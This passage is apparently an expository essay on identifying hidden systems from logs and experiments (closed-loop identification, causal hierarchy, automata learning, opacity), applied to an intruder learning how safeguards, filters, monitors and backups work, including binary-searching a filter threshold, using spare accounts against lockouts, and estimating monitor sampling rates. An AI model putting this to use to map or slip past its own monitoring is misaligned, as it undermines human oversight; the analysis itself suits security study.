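Now $a$ and $bk$ affect the queue at different times, so the observer can estimate them separately and can read $k$ from the admissions. In *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975) worked out exactly when an observer can identify a system run by a fixed linear controller with no noise and no outside signal. Roughly, the controller must be complex or delayed enough relative to the system it controls.

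This third way depends on an assumption that an observer cannot test from the data. The record would look exactly the same if admissions had no effect on the queue and the queue instead depended on its own length two hours earlier, with a coefficient of $-bk$. Gustavsson and colleagues conclude that an observer has to know the order of the system, roughly how far back its past affects its present, before the experiment, because it is impossible to check afterwards whether the system was identifiable.

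What an observer can infer about a network also depends on where outside signals enter it. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers, 2016) compares two three-node networks that receive the same two signals at the same nodes. In one, influence runs from node 1 to node 2 to node 3, and the equations have only one solution. In the other, it runs from node 1 to node 3 to node 2. Every movement of node 3 then follows from that of node 1, so the observer cannot tell which of them node 2 is responding to. Similarly, if two monitors read the same traffic and an alarm depends on one of them, an outsider may not learn which until something affects only one monitor.

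Even when the data contain the answer, the observer needs a suitable method. A Linköping University exercise supplies 10,000 measurements from a controlled system with a varying reference signal. Spectral analysis of them produces a false peak with little estimated uncertainty. A model with the right structure for the system is also far off if it leaves out the noise, while one that describes both is very close. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* that fitting a neural network directly to a system's inputs and outputs can also miss the true system, even with infinite data. Their own method needs an injected signal and a known controller.

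### Defences that respond to what they guard against

Many safeguards are controllers of this kind. A filter may tighten when attacks increase, or managers may assign more reviewers when incidents rise. If the response is quick and proportionate, the number of successful attacks stays low and steady, and an observer who sees only that number can't tell whether the threat is weak or the defence is strong.

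The defence's effort may be more informative than its results. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, studied heat exchangers that slowly clog with deposits. The controller makes the incoming hot stream hotter to keep the outgoing cold stream at the right temperature, so the clogging is visible in the hot stream's temperature but much less clearly in the cold stream's. The researchers could identify the declining rate of heat transfer from the recorded temperatures, without a test signal or the controller's gain, because they already knew the physical equations. Similarly, an outsider who knew enough about how a security team worked might learn more from its overtime than from its incident count.

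Some disturbances reveal more about a system than others. *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines how engineers model the equipment that draws power from an electricity grid. Small fluctuations occur constantly inside and outside the equipment, and the observed relation between voltage and current is a weighted average of the equipment's response and the grid's. If all the fluctuations came from inside, the relation would describe only the grid. A large outside disturbance, such as a short circuit elsewhere, makes the equipment's response dominate, but such events are rare. In the queue, chance bursts of suspicious requests correspond to the fluctuations inside the equipment, and the network fault corresponds to the large outside disturbance. An observer of a well-regulated defence may therefore learn more from one such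 fault than from months of ordinary traffic.

Changing a defence's settings can therefore reveal information about the system. A defender may vary the strength of the throttle to be less predictable, but each visible change is a natural experiment on the parts that stay the same. If the service alternates between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, the observer can work out $a$ and $b$, and hence what would happen with no throttle, even if they don't know which setting will apply tomorrow.

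If the observer sees only the queue and not the admissions, it cannot find $a$ from the shares 0.4 and −0.1 alone. But if the operators announce that they doubled the throttle's strength and changed nothing else, the observer can subtract −0.1 from 0.4 to get $bk = 0.5$ under the old setting, then add that to 0.4 to get $a = 0.9$.

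## Why correlations do not settle what an intervention would do

The observer of the queue knew which quantities affected which, because admissions fill a queue and the throttle controls admissions. An observer of an unfamiliar system may not know this. Suppose an alarm and a shutdown appear in a log in exactly the same 10% of hours. The alarm may trigger the shutdown, the shutdown may set off the alarm (as when a machine beeps on losing power), or a hidden event, such as a part overheating, may cause both.

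The log is the same in all three cases, but the effects of interfering are different:

| Mechanism | Chance of a shutdown if someone sets off the alarm | Chance of a shutdown if someone silences the alarm | Chance of an alarm if someone forces a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm causes shutdown | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Shutdown causes alarm | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Hidden event causes both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

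An intruder who silences the alarm will prevent shutdowns only if the alarm causes them.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A *structural causal model* describes a mechanism like this exactly. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: background variables that the model does not explain, the variables that it does explain, a function that computes each explained variable from other variables, and a probability distribution over the background. For the alarm $A$ and the shutdown $S$, let $U$ be a background variable that equals 1 in 10% of hours and 0 otherwise. In the order of the table, the mechanisms are

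$$A \leftarrow U,\; S \leftarrow A \qquad\qquad S \leftarrow U,\; A \leftarrow S \qquad\qquad A \leftarrow U,\; S \leftarrow U$$

If the arrows were equals signs, all three mechanisms would have the same solution, $A = S = U$. The arrows show which variable depends on which. The intervention $do(A=1)$ replaces the function for $A$ with the constant 1 and leaves the function for $S$ unchanged. If $S$'s function is $S \leftarrow A$, a shutdown is certain. Otherwise $S$ still equals $U$, and the chance of a shutdown is 10%. So $P(S=1 \mid A=1)$ is 1 under every mechanism, but $P(S=1 \mid do(A=1))$ is 1 or 0.1, depending on the mechanism.

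The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such models into three layers, which he called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers the probabilities in the log, and doing covers the results of interventions. Imagining covers *counterfactuals*, questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Even perfect experiments can leave counterfactual questions open. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of all patients recover, whether or not they take a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. A randomised trial would give the same result in both cases, so it cannot show whether a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it.

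### Which arrows a log can reveal

The direction of influence can sometimes be inferred from a log of three or more variables, but not from a log of only two. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, knowing one of them doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose a sensor triggers an alarm and the alarm triggers a shutdown, with occasional errors at each step. The sensor and the shutdown are correlated, but they are conditionally independent given the alarm. The same would be true if the influence ran the other way, or if the alarm caused both of the others.

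If two unrelated sensors can trigger the same alarm, their readings are independent, but they become correlated once the observer knows that the alarm is on, because if one sensor is quiet, the other has probably tripped. In a causal diagram that links each sensor only to the alarm, this pattern arises only when both arrows point to the alarm.

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) generalizes this into a test for causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. Assume for now that there are no loops and no hidden common causes. Two graphs are then *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they can produce exactly the same probability distributions, if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall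 into 11 equivalence classes, only four of which contain a single graph. If all three variables are directly linked, conditional independences do not determine the direction of any arrow.

Equivalent graphs can still imply very different effects for the same intervention. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, each variable in a chain of three copies the one before it, with occasional errors. If the error rate is 10% at each step and influence runs from the first variable to the third, the third is on 82% of the time after the first is switched on. If influence runs the other way, switching on the first has no effect on the third, which is still on 50% of the time.

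We can also use the meeting arrows to work out the direction of others further along. Suppose two independent sensors are linked to an alarm, 5% of alarms occur without a shutdown, and the sensors carry no information about shutdowns beyond what the alarm gives. If shutdowns caused alarms, or a hidden event caused both, the sensors would be unrelated to shutdowns. But the log shows more shutdowns when a sensor trips, so the alarm must cause the shutdown. This wouldn't work if the alarm and the shutdown always coincided, because their columns in the log would be identical and we couldn't use a third column to tell them apart.

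Hidden common causes make each equivalence class larger. Vibration in the building might trip a sensor and separately set off the alarm, which would produce the same correlation as a wire from sensor to alarm. Verma and Pearl mark a link due to a hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow and extend their test to graphs in which only some variables are visible. In the example, an observer can still infer the arrow from alarm to shutdown, but not the arrows from the sensors to the alarm. An intruder could learn that silencing the alarm would prevent shutdowns without learning whether jamming a sensor would silence the alarm. *Markov Equivalence for Ancestral Graphs* (Ali, Richardson and Spirtes, 2009) gives conditions for equivalence that also cover selection, where some variable determines which cases are recorded.

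These inferences treat an independence in the log as evidence that a link is missing. As Verma and Pearl acknowledge, someone could choose a model's parameters so that two influences cancel exactly and the log shows an independence that the graph does not imply. They cite work by Spirtes and colleagues showing that, under reasonable assumptions, such coincidences have probability zero. That result is less reassuring for engineered systems than for natural ones, because engineers often aim for cancellation. Cancellation concealed the stored energy in Kalman's matched circuit, and a controller that perfectly offset a disturbance would make the output look unrelated to it.

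### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues ask how often the lower layers determine the higher ones. They say a layer *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a true model $M^*$, if every structural causal model that has the same observable variables and agrees with $M^*$ on everything in the lower layer also agrees with it on everything in the higher layer. They prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

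The theorem covers models without causal loops and with finitely many observable variables, each taking finitely many values. Bareinboim and colleagues group together all models that imply the same answer to every counterfactual question and represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where a collapse occurs have measure zero, meaning that they have no volume in that space. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero. A collapse is still possible: if $X$ is a fair coin flip and $Y$ simply copies it, experiments determine all the counterfactuals.

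The "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to imagining. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces the same log but responds differently to some intervention. If the true model contains causal influences between observable variables, one can build such an alternative by replacing them all with a single hidden random variable that draws whole rows of the log with the right frequencies. In that model, setting one variable by hand affects none of the others.

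If the true model has no such influences, one can add an influence that never shows in the log. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be hidden fair coins. Suppose the alarm sounds when they match. The system shuts down when $U_1$ is 1, and also when the alarm sounds while $U_1$ is 0 and $U_2$ is 1. This second condition never occurs without intervention, since the alarm is silent when the coins differ. In the log, alarms and shutdowns look like two unrelated coin flips, but forcing the alarm on raises the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 75%. An observer who sees no correlation therefore can't conclude that the alarm has no effect on shutdowns.

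Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would help, because the mechanisms are observationally equivalent. But Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. A failure to collapse means only that the log leaves at least one question about interventions open when the observer assumes nothing further. An observer may still be able to answer the question that matters to them, especially if they know something about how the system works.

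### Assumptions that help, and what they cost

The most useful thing to know is the causal graph. If an observer knows it and there are no hidden common causes, they can use the log to compute the effect of any intervention on the visible variables. Bareinboim and colleagues show why the graph matters with a simulated drug. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if every patient had taken the drug, only 25% would have survived, and if none had, 40% would have. Doctors had mostly given it to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom had a natural resistance to the disease.

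An observer who knows that blood pressure is the only thing that influenced the doctors can correct for it with the adjustment formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Here $z$ is the patient's blood pressure. Among treated patients, everyone with high blood pressure survived but only 1.6% of the others did. About 24% of the population had high blood pressure, so the formula gives a survival rate of $0.24 \times 1 + 0.76 \times 0.016$, or about 25%, if everyone were treated. An observer of a defended system faces the same problem when operators switch on an extra filter mainly during attacks, because more successful attacks will then occur with the filter on than with it off.

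When there are hidden common causes, knowing the causal graph is only sometimes enough to predict what an intervention would do. Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of rules for rewriting expressions about interventions as expressions an observer can read off the log, wherever the graph allows it. For example, suppose a hidden event influences both the alarm and the shutdown, but the alarm acts on the shutdown only through a visible relay that the event does not affect. The observer can still work out what setting off the alarm would do, but couldn't without the relay. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph and the same log, but an intervention succeeds with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

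Predicting an intervention's effect from correlations with a causal graph requires knowing which arrows are absent, because each missing arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. A system's designers may know this, but an outsider would have to guess or find the plans.

An observer who doesn't know the graph may be able to infer the direction of causation from the shape of the noise. Suppose a server's load varies evenly between −1 and 1 around its usual level, and the delay equals the load plus an independent error that also varies evenly between −1 and 1. At every load, the delay varies over a range of the same width. But the range of possible loads depends on the delay. If the delay is 2, the load must be 1, whereas if the delay is 0, the load could be anything from −1 to 1. So the delay can't be causing the load with an independent error added. With Gaussian (bell-shaped)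 noise, both directions would fit equally well. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), an observer can learn every linear model with non-Gaussian noise from observational data alone, as long as there are no hidden common causes.

The hidden lottery would produce the same log, so the observer has to rule it out on other grounds. Ibeling and Icard prove a related result about counterfactuals. No assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from observations and experiments can be verified statistically, even with experiments.

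The observer can also compare settings. Suppose the alarm sounds in 10% of hours at one site and 30% at another. At both sites, 90% of alarms bring a shutdown, and 5% of hours without an alarm have one too. The share of shutdowns that come with an alarm is then 67% at the first site and 89% at the second. If alarms cause shutdowns, only the alarm rate has to differ between the sites. If shutdowns cause alarms, both the shutdown rate and the way the alarm responds to shutdowns must differ, and by exactly the amounts that keep the 90% and 5% figures the same at both sites. The observer can look for such stable relationships with *invariant causal prediction*, a method Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (2017) explains that the method can use data from different settings even if the observer doesn't know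 what changed between them. The observer must still assume that the shutdown mechanism itself did not change. If the second site has newer shutdown hardware, the comparison may mislead.

### Bounds on the effect of an intervention

Without such assumptions, a log can still put bounds on the effect of an intervention. In 10% of hours the alarm would go off anyway, and if an alarm set off by hand works like any other, forcing it on in those hours changes nothing and the shutdown still happens. The log doesn't show what forcing it on would do in the other 90%, so the chance of a shutdown under $do(A=1)$ is between 10% and 100%. By the same reasoning, the chance under $do(A=0)$ is between 0% and 10%. The width of each interval is the share of time that the system is not already in the forced state, so a log is least informative about interventions that force the system into a state it is rarely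 in.

An outside source of randomness can narrow the range. Suppose a company invites a random half of its teams to switch on a new monitor, and the other teams can't get it:

| Teams | On, caught misuse | On, caught nothing | Off, caught misuse | Off, caught nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 45% | 15% | 4% | 36% |
| Not invited | – | – | 10% | 90% |

In the trial, 75% of the teams with the monitor caught misuse, compared with 10% of those without it. That suggests an improvement of 65 percentage points, but the teams that accepted the monitor may have been those with the most misuse to catch. The rate without the monitor is 10%, measured among teams that were not invited to use it. If every team had the monitor, at least 45% would catch misuse (75% of the 60% that accepted), and as many as 85% would if all of the 40% that declined also caught some. The trial therefore only partially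 identifies the monitor's effect, which lies between 35 and 75 percentage points.

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) gives a general method for such problems. A team's choice can depend on the invitation in four ways (switch the monitor on only if invited, only if not invited, always or never), and its result can depend on the monitor in four ways, which makes 16 types of team. The log puts linear constraints on the share of each type, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the smallest and largest effects that satisfy them. The method requires only that the invitations are random and affect the result solely through the monitor.

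*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) points out that the data sometimes contradict these conditions. Suppose 15% of the invited teams had left the monitor off and still caught misuse. Then at least 15% of teams should catch misuse without any monitors, but only 10% of the uninvited teams did. No mixture of the 16 types fits those figures, so either the invitations weren't random or they had some other effect, such as making teams more alert.

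Balke and Pearl also put bounds on counterfactuals. Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses, and her attendance influences his. Both missed the last party, and we want the probability that Bob would have gone if Ann had. If he misses parties with Ann only because of things like illness, the probability is 90%. If he misses them only because he is angry with her, and when angry he does the opposite of whatever she does, it is 100%, because staying away when she did shows that he wasn't angry. Across all the mechanisms that fit the percentages, the probability lies between 8/9 and 1.

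### How many experiments it takes to find the graph

An observer who can intervene may not need many experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) considers an experimenter who can randomise any number of variables at once. For $N$ variables, $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$ experiments are always enough to find the whole causal graph, and in the worst case all of them are needed. An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs up to $N-1$ experiments when $N > 2$. For a thousand variables, the worst case is 10 experiments for the first experimenter and 999 for the second.

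Fewer experiments are needed because each one tests many pairs of variables at once. Randomising one variable of a pair shows whether it affects the other, but randomising both shows nothing about their relationship. Suppose eight variables are labelled with the binary numbers 000 to 111, and each of three experiments randomises the variables with a 1 in a different position. Any two labels differ in at least one position, so for every pair, some experiment randomises only one of the two variables. Passive observation serves as the fourth experiment because it shows which pairs are directly linked.

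These figures assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback, and that the experimenter can read the independences without error. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) proves that if a method has to allow for hidden causes, the number of interventions needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of its logarithm, even if the system turns out to have no hidden causes. In the alarm example, if there are no hidden events, setting off the alarm is enough to complete the graph, because either a shutdown reliably follows or the shutdown must be the cause. If there might be hidden events, the experimenter also has to force a shutdown.

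### Certifying that the remaining candidates agree

An intruder who can only interfere with the alarm does not need to force a shutdown to learn whether shutdowns cause alarms or a hidden event causes both. In either case, interfering with the alarm would not affect shutdowns. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) build a method on this idea in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. The method starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations and gives each intervention a score, which is higher the further the intervention departs from what the observer saw. Among the interventions that score within a set limit, it repeatedly runs one on which some candidates disagree, by default the lowest-scoring, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when no intervention within the limit would separate the remaining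 candidates. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining candidate then correctly predicts the result of every intervention within the limit.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this by observation alone. The minimum error depends on the two candidates that fit the observations but disagree about the largest share of interventions. Whatever an observer concludes from the log, at least one of these candidates, if true, would give them an expected error rate of at least half that share. More data doesn't lower this minimum if it leaves the same configurations unseen.

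The researchers tested the method on neural networks given images of three handwritten digits. One digit points to one of the other two, and the network has to determine whether that digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits were close to red and low digits close to green. Networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the one based on shape 26% of the time, because they had learned to use the colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour in training, the error on edited images fell to 3% as the number of training images grew.

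In an audit of 18 networks, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network would respond to every edit within the cost limit. Random edits were about eight times as costly in total. The certificate was correct whenever the true description of the network was among the candidates.

In three of the networks, a component bypassed a unit that every candidate description relied on. When the researchers allowed interventions on that unit and raised the limit on total intervention, 97% of the runs ended with a wrong certificate, and the procedure did not detect the error. The method tests only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and here they all made the same false prediction. Twenty random interventions, run afterwards as a check, exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. Choosing interventions at random from the start exposed the mistake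 in 97% of runs, but required much more intervention. An intruder who tests a safeguard only where their theories about it differ could be misled in the same way.

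## Safeguards that never act while being watched

Random tests caught most of the wrong certificates in that audit because the bypass often changed the networks' behaviour. Random tests would rarely detect a safeguard that responds only to one rare series of events, such as the backup in the toy example, which acts only if the gate fails.

Such safeguards are easier to analyse if we treat the hidden system as a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to another state or leaves it where it is, and the output depends on the current state. This is a *Moore machine*, named after Edward Moore, who asked in a 1956 paper what an experimenter could learn about such a machine by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs.

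### Moore's thought experiments

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter assumes nothing about it beforehand. Any record the experimenter collects could also have come from a different machine, one that behaves exactly like the first but counts its inputs and changes its behaviour one step after the record ends. Counting requires extra states, so the experimenter needs to know a limit on the number of states to rule such machines out.

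Knowing how a machine responds to every possible series of inputs may not be enough to know what is inside it. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives two ten-state machines wired so differently that neither can reproduce the other's internal moves. Yet each state of one has a counterpart in the other that gives the same outputs for every series of inputs. The paper also proves that merging all the states that no inputs can distinguish gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states. No experiment can reveal more than this smallest machine, which won't include a spare server that takes over without changing the output.

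An experiment can also destroy the information it was meant to collect. Suppose a service treats each account as trusted, on watch or flagged, and the user can see only whether the account is locked:

| State at the start | After an ordinary request | After an odd request |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Open, and trusted | Open, and trusted |
| On watch | Open, and trusted | Locked for good |
| Flagged | Locked for good | Locked for good |

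If an ordinary request goes through, the account was either trusted or on watch. Either way it is now trusted, so no later request can show which it was. If an odd request locks the account, it was either on watch or flagged, and again the user can't find out which. A user with two accounts in the same state could try the ordinary request on one and the odd request on the other, and work out which state they started in. Moore found a machine with this property, and Calude and colleagues recount that later researchers proposed such machines as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

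### The combination lock

Suppose a machine outputs 0 until it receives ten particular symbols in the right order, each from a set of ten, and then outputs 1. The 1 might represent a door opening or an alarm sounding. Only one of the $10^{10}$ possible ten-symbol sequences produces it. Any record that doesn't contain that sequence also fits a one-state machine that always outputs 0.

Choosing the inputs doesn't help much. Angluin (1988) proves in *Queries and Concept Learning* that finding a secret string of $n$ binary digits by asking about one string at a time can take $2^n - 1$ questions. In her argument, an opponent who hasn't yet chosen the secret says no to every guess and crosses it off. All the answers remain truthful as long as one string is left. The same argument gives $10^{10} - 1$ questions for the ten-symbol lock, whatever strategy the learner uses.

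Trying every sequence at one attempt per second would take about 317 years. An intruder with ten thousand copies of the lock could do it in under twelve days, so the number of copies they can get matters more than how well they reason about the results.

So passivity doesn't cause this limit, and a passive observer may even have the advantage here. If an operator enters the combination once while someone is recording, the recording contains what an experimenter might have needed centuries to find. A small leak of information is almost as damaging. If the lock clicked after each correct symbol, an experimenter could find the symbols one at a time, in at most a hundred attempts.

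Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, show that the lock is hard to learn because one of its states is hard to reach. They define a machine's *cover time* as the length of a random series of inputs that has at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever it starts. If the cover time grows only polynomially with the number of states, a learner can work out the whole machine in polynomial time without ever resetting it, even if some of the outputs are wrong. The learner finds a *homing sequence*, a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has ended up in, and repeats it to return to a state it can recognise.

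The method needs an upper limit on the cover time, which the learner has to get from another source. Ron and Rubinfeld point out that no efficient experiment can even roughly estimate the cover time, because a one-state machine, with a cover time of 1, is very hard to tell apart from a combination lock, with an exponential one. An intruder who has explored a system thoroughly may therefore be unable to tell whether they have seen all of it or missed a part behind such a lock.

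### Hiding a secret among innocent runs

A designer may want an event to stay hidden even if it happens often. The theory of *discrete-event systems*, which describes a system by its states and the events that move it between them, has a precise condition for this. An observer sees only some of the events. A secret is *opaque* if every run of the system that contains it leaves the same visible trace as some run that doesn't.

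The silent sampler makes the copying of requests opaque. If reviewers sometimes suspend an account, but only after reading a copied request, copying is no longer opaque, because a suspension proves that a request was copied. Operators could restore opacity by also suspending a few accounts at random, but some innocent users would then lose access.

Designers can check for opacity by building a second machine that lists every state the system could be in, given what has been visible so far. After a request passes, the list contains both "copied" and "not copied". In the design without random suspensions, the list contains only "copied" after a suspension. The secret is opaque if and only if no visible trace leads to a list made up entirely of secret states. A system with 20 states can have about a million such lists. In general, the check is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe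 makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

Opacity doesn't prevent good guesses, because one innocent run with the same trace satisfies the definition, however unlikely that run is. If 99% of suspensions followed copying, the secret would still be opaque, but a suspended user could be 99% sure that theirs did too. But the definition assumes that the observer has a complete description of the system, so an opaque secret stays opaque even if the plans leak.

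### Learning a machine from its log

An observer without a machine's plans has to infer how it works from its log. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a standard of success for such learners that does not depend on speed. The learner sees an endless stream of examples and revises its guess after each one. It *identifies* the target *in the limit* if its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even if it never knows that they have.

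Suppose a website displays only the posts that its filter permits, so an observer never sees what the filter blocks. Gold proved that no learner in this position can always settle on the correct set of permitted posts if the possibilities include every finite set and at least one infinite set. To see why, suppose the learner sees one post from the infinite set repeatedly until it guesses that the filter permits only that post. It then sees a second post from that set as well, until it guesses that the filter permits just those two, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, it fails on a finite set. If it always makes the next guess, every post in the infinite set eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

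According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a learner without negative examples cannot distinguish a language from a larger one that contains it. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) reports that Gold's result rules out learning most families of practical interest, including the *regular languages* (the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognise). Dana Angluin later found the exact condition for success, which is that each set in the family must have a finite "tell-tale" group of members that no smaller set in the family fully contains.

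However, an intruder may not need to identify the filter. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's contrasting result that, for any countable family of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce new valid strings from positive examples alone. The learner can stay within a safe part of the language without ever finding where the language ends. In the example, the observer could learn to write new posts that pass, but might still not know whether the filter would pass a particular post they wanted to publish.

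Seeing the intermediate steps also helps. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues added traces of the machine's computation to Gold's model and found that learners could then identify languages at every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages by complexity. A public debug log might help an observer of a safeguard in the same way.

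The toy gate's log does show which requests failed. From successful and failed requests together, a learner can identify any finite-state machine once the log includes a *characteristic sample*, a set of examples from which a given algorithm recovers the machine, even if more correct examples are added. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) gives the requirements for a Moore machine. The examples must reach every state by its shortest route, try every possible input there, and include continuations that tell the states apart. For the ten-symbol lock, the log must therefore contain the combination.

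If part of the sample is missing, the learner relies on default assumptions. The simplest of Giantamidis and Tripakis's three algorithms assumes that an input it has never seen in a given state leaves the machine in that state. Given an uneventful log, a learner that picks the smallest machine consistent with it would infer a single state and no lock. Preferring simple explanations is usually sensible, but it biases a learner against inferring backups, because a backup adds machinery that normal operation doesn't need.

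Finding the smallest consistent machine can also take too much computation. Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that even a fairly small machine can be hard to find. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always keep the number of states below a fixed power of the minimum.

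These results allow for awkwardly chosen sets of examples, but a passive observer typically has one continuous run. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) proves that finding the smallest machine that fits such a run is still NP-complete, even with only two input symbols and two outputs. The learner has to decide which moments in the run share a state, and two moments can't share one if the same inputs later led to different outputs. This is like colouring a map so that no neighbouring countries match, and the proof turns colouring problems into runs. Like the earlier results, it concerns the worst case, so a real log might be much easier to learn from.

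### What questions and random checks add

In 1987 Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that learns any finite-state machine from two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses an input and sees what the machine does. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher who knows the real one either confirms it or gives an input on which the two differ. *DFA learning*, lecture notes from Oxford, explains that the number of queries L\* needs is polynomial in quantities such as the number of states.

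A learner depends almost entirely on the teacher to learn a combination lock. When the learner proposes a machine with no lock, the teacher replies with the combination, which an intruder would have to find without that help.

Many machines are easier to learn than the ten-symbol lock, where it takes nine inputs to distinguish the starting state from the state after one correct symbol. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (2023) reports that in practical applications, a series of one or two inputs is often enough to distinguish any two states, and gives an algorithm that learns such machines without equivalence queries.

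A learner without a teacher can instead check a hypothesis against random examples. Angluin shows that a hypothesis that is wrong about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples passes $q$ independent random checks with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. A thousand checks would very probably expose a hypothesis that was wrong about 1% of examples. But if each check were a random ten-symbol sequence, the hypothesis that there is no lock would have a 99.99999% chance of passing all thousand.

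### What a quiet record rules out

The same arithmetic shows how much an observer can conclude from a safeguard's silence. Suppose a safeguard reacts visibly to a fraction $p$ of requests, independently each time. The probability of no reaction in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest value of $p$ that would leave at least a 5% chance of a quiet record is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

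where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* and use the result as a 95% upper bound. After 300 quiet requests the bound is still about 1%. If the rate really is 1%, an intruder who goes on to make 100 more requests has a 63% chance of setting off at least one reaction.

Lower rates take proportionally longer to rule out. Anthropic's lowest reported sampling rate in August was 0.02%. Even if every sampled request had a visible consequence, an observer would need about 15,000 requests without one to bring the bound down to that level.

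The bound applies only to requests like those in the record. Three hundred harmless requests are little evidence of how the safeguard reacts to harmful ones. If the gate was working during all of them, they also provide no evidence about the backup. An observer who relies on a long quiet record has to assume that the safeguard would not distinguish the planned action from the earlier requests.

### Where choosing the inputs helps most

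The gate's threshold is a very different problem from the lock. As described earlier, an observer who knows the scoring formula can narrow the threshold to a gap of about $2/n$ by watching $n$ ordinary requests. An observer who can also choose the scores can halve the gap with each request, leaving a gap of $2^{-n}$ after $n$ requests. Narrowing the gap to a millionth takes about two million ordinary requests but only 20 chosen ones.

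*Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (Habermehl and Loulergue, 2026) gives an example in which the only data are that a machine accepts the number 0 and rejects 100. If the boundary is a single cut-off among whole numbers, it could be in any of 100 places, and a learner who can ask questions needs only seven questions to find it.

Choosing inputs helps here because each answer eliminates half the remaining possibilities, whereas a failed attempt on a lock eliminates only one. Angluin generalises the lock example. If every pair of possible sets has the same elements in common, then in the worst case a membership query or a guess at the whole set eliminates at most one possibility, so the number of questions grows with the number of possibilities rather than its logarithm.

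A defender can slow down halving by punishing blocked requests. With 100 possible cut-offs, an intruder who can be blocked any number of times needs at most seven requests. If the second block closes the account, they need up to 14. They can work upwards in shrinking steps of 14, 13, 12 and so on until the first block, then work up through the values within the last step one at a time. If the first block closes the account, they have to work upwards one value at a time from 1, which can take 99 requests. An intruder with enough spare accounts still needs at most seven.

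### Beliefs that nobody tests

An intruder who fears what will happen if a request fails may never send it. In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this result a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the players see. But their beliefs about the consequences of moves that nobody makes can be wrong, and the players will see nothing that corrects them.

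Suppose an intruder gains 5 if they get through, loses 10 if a backup catches them, and gets 0 if they do nothing. They will try only if they think the probability of a backup is below one third. An intruder who puts it at one half will leave the gate alone, and years of watching won't change that estimate, even if there is no backup. An intruder who puts it at one tenth will try, and will learn whether there is a backup. Under these conditions, an intruder can stay too cautious indefinitely, but will discover any overconfidence by acting on it.

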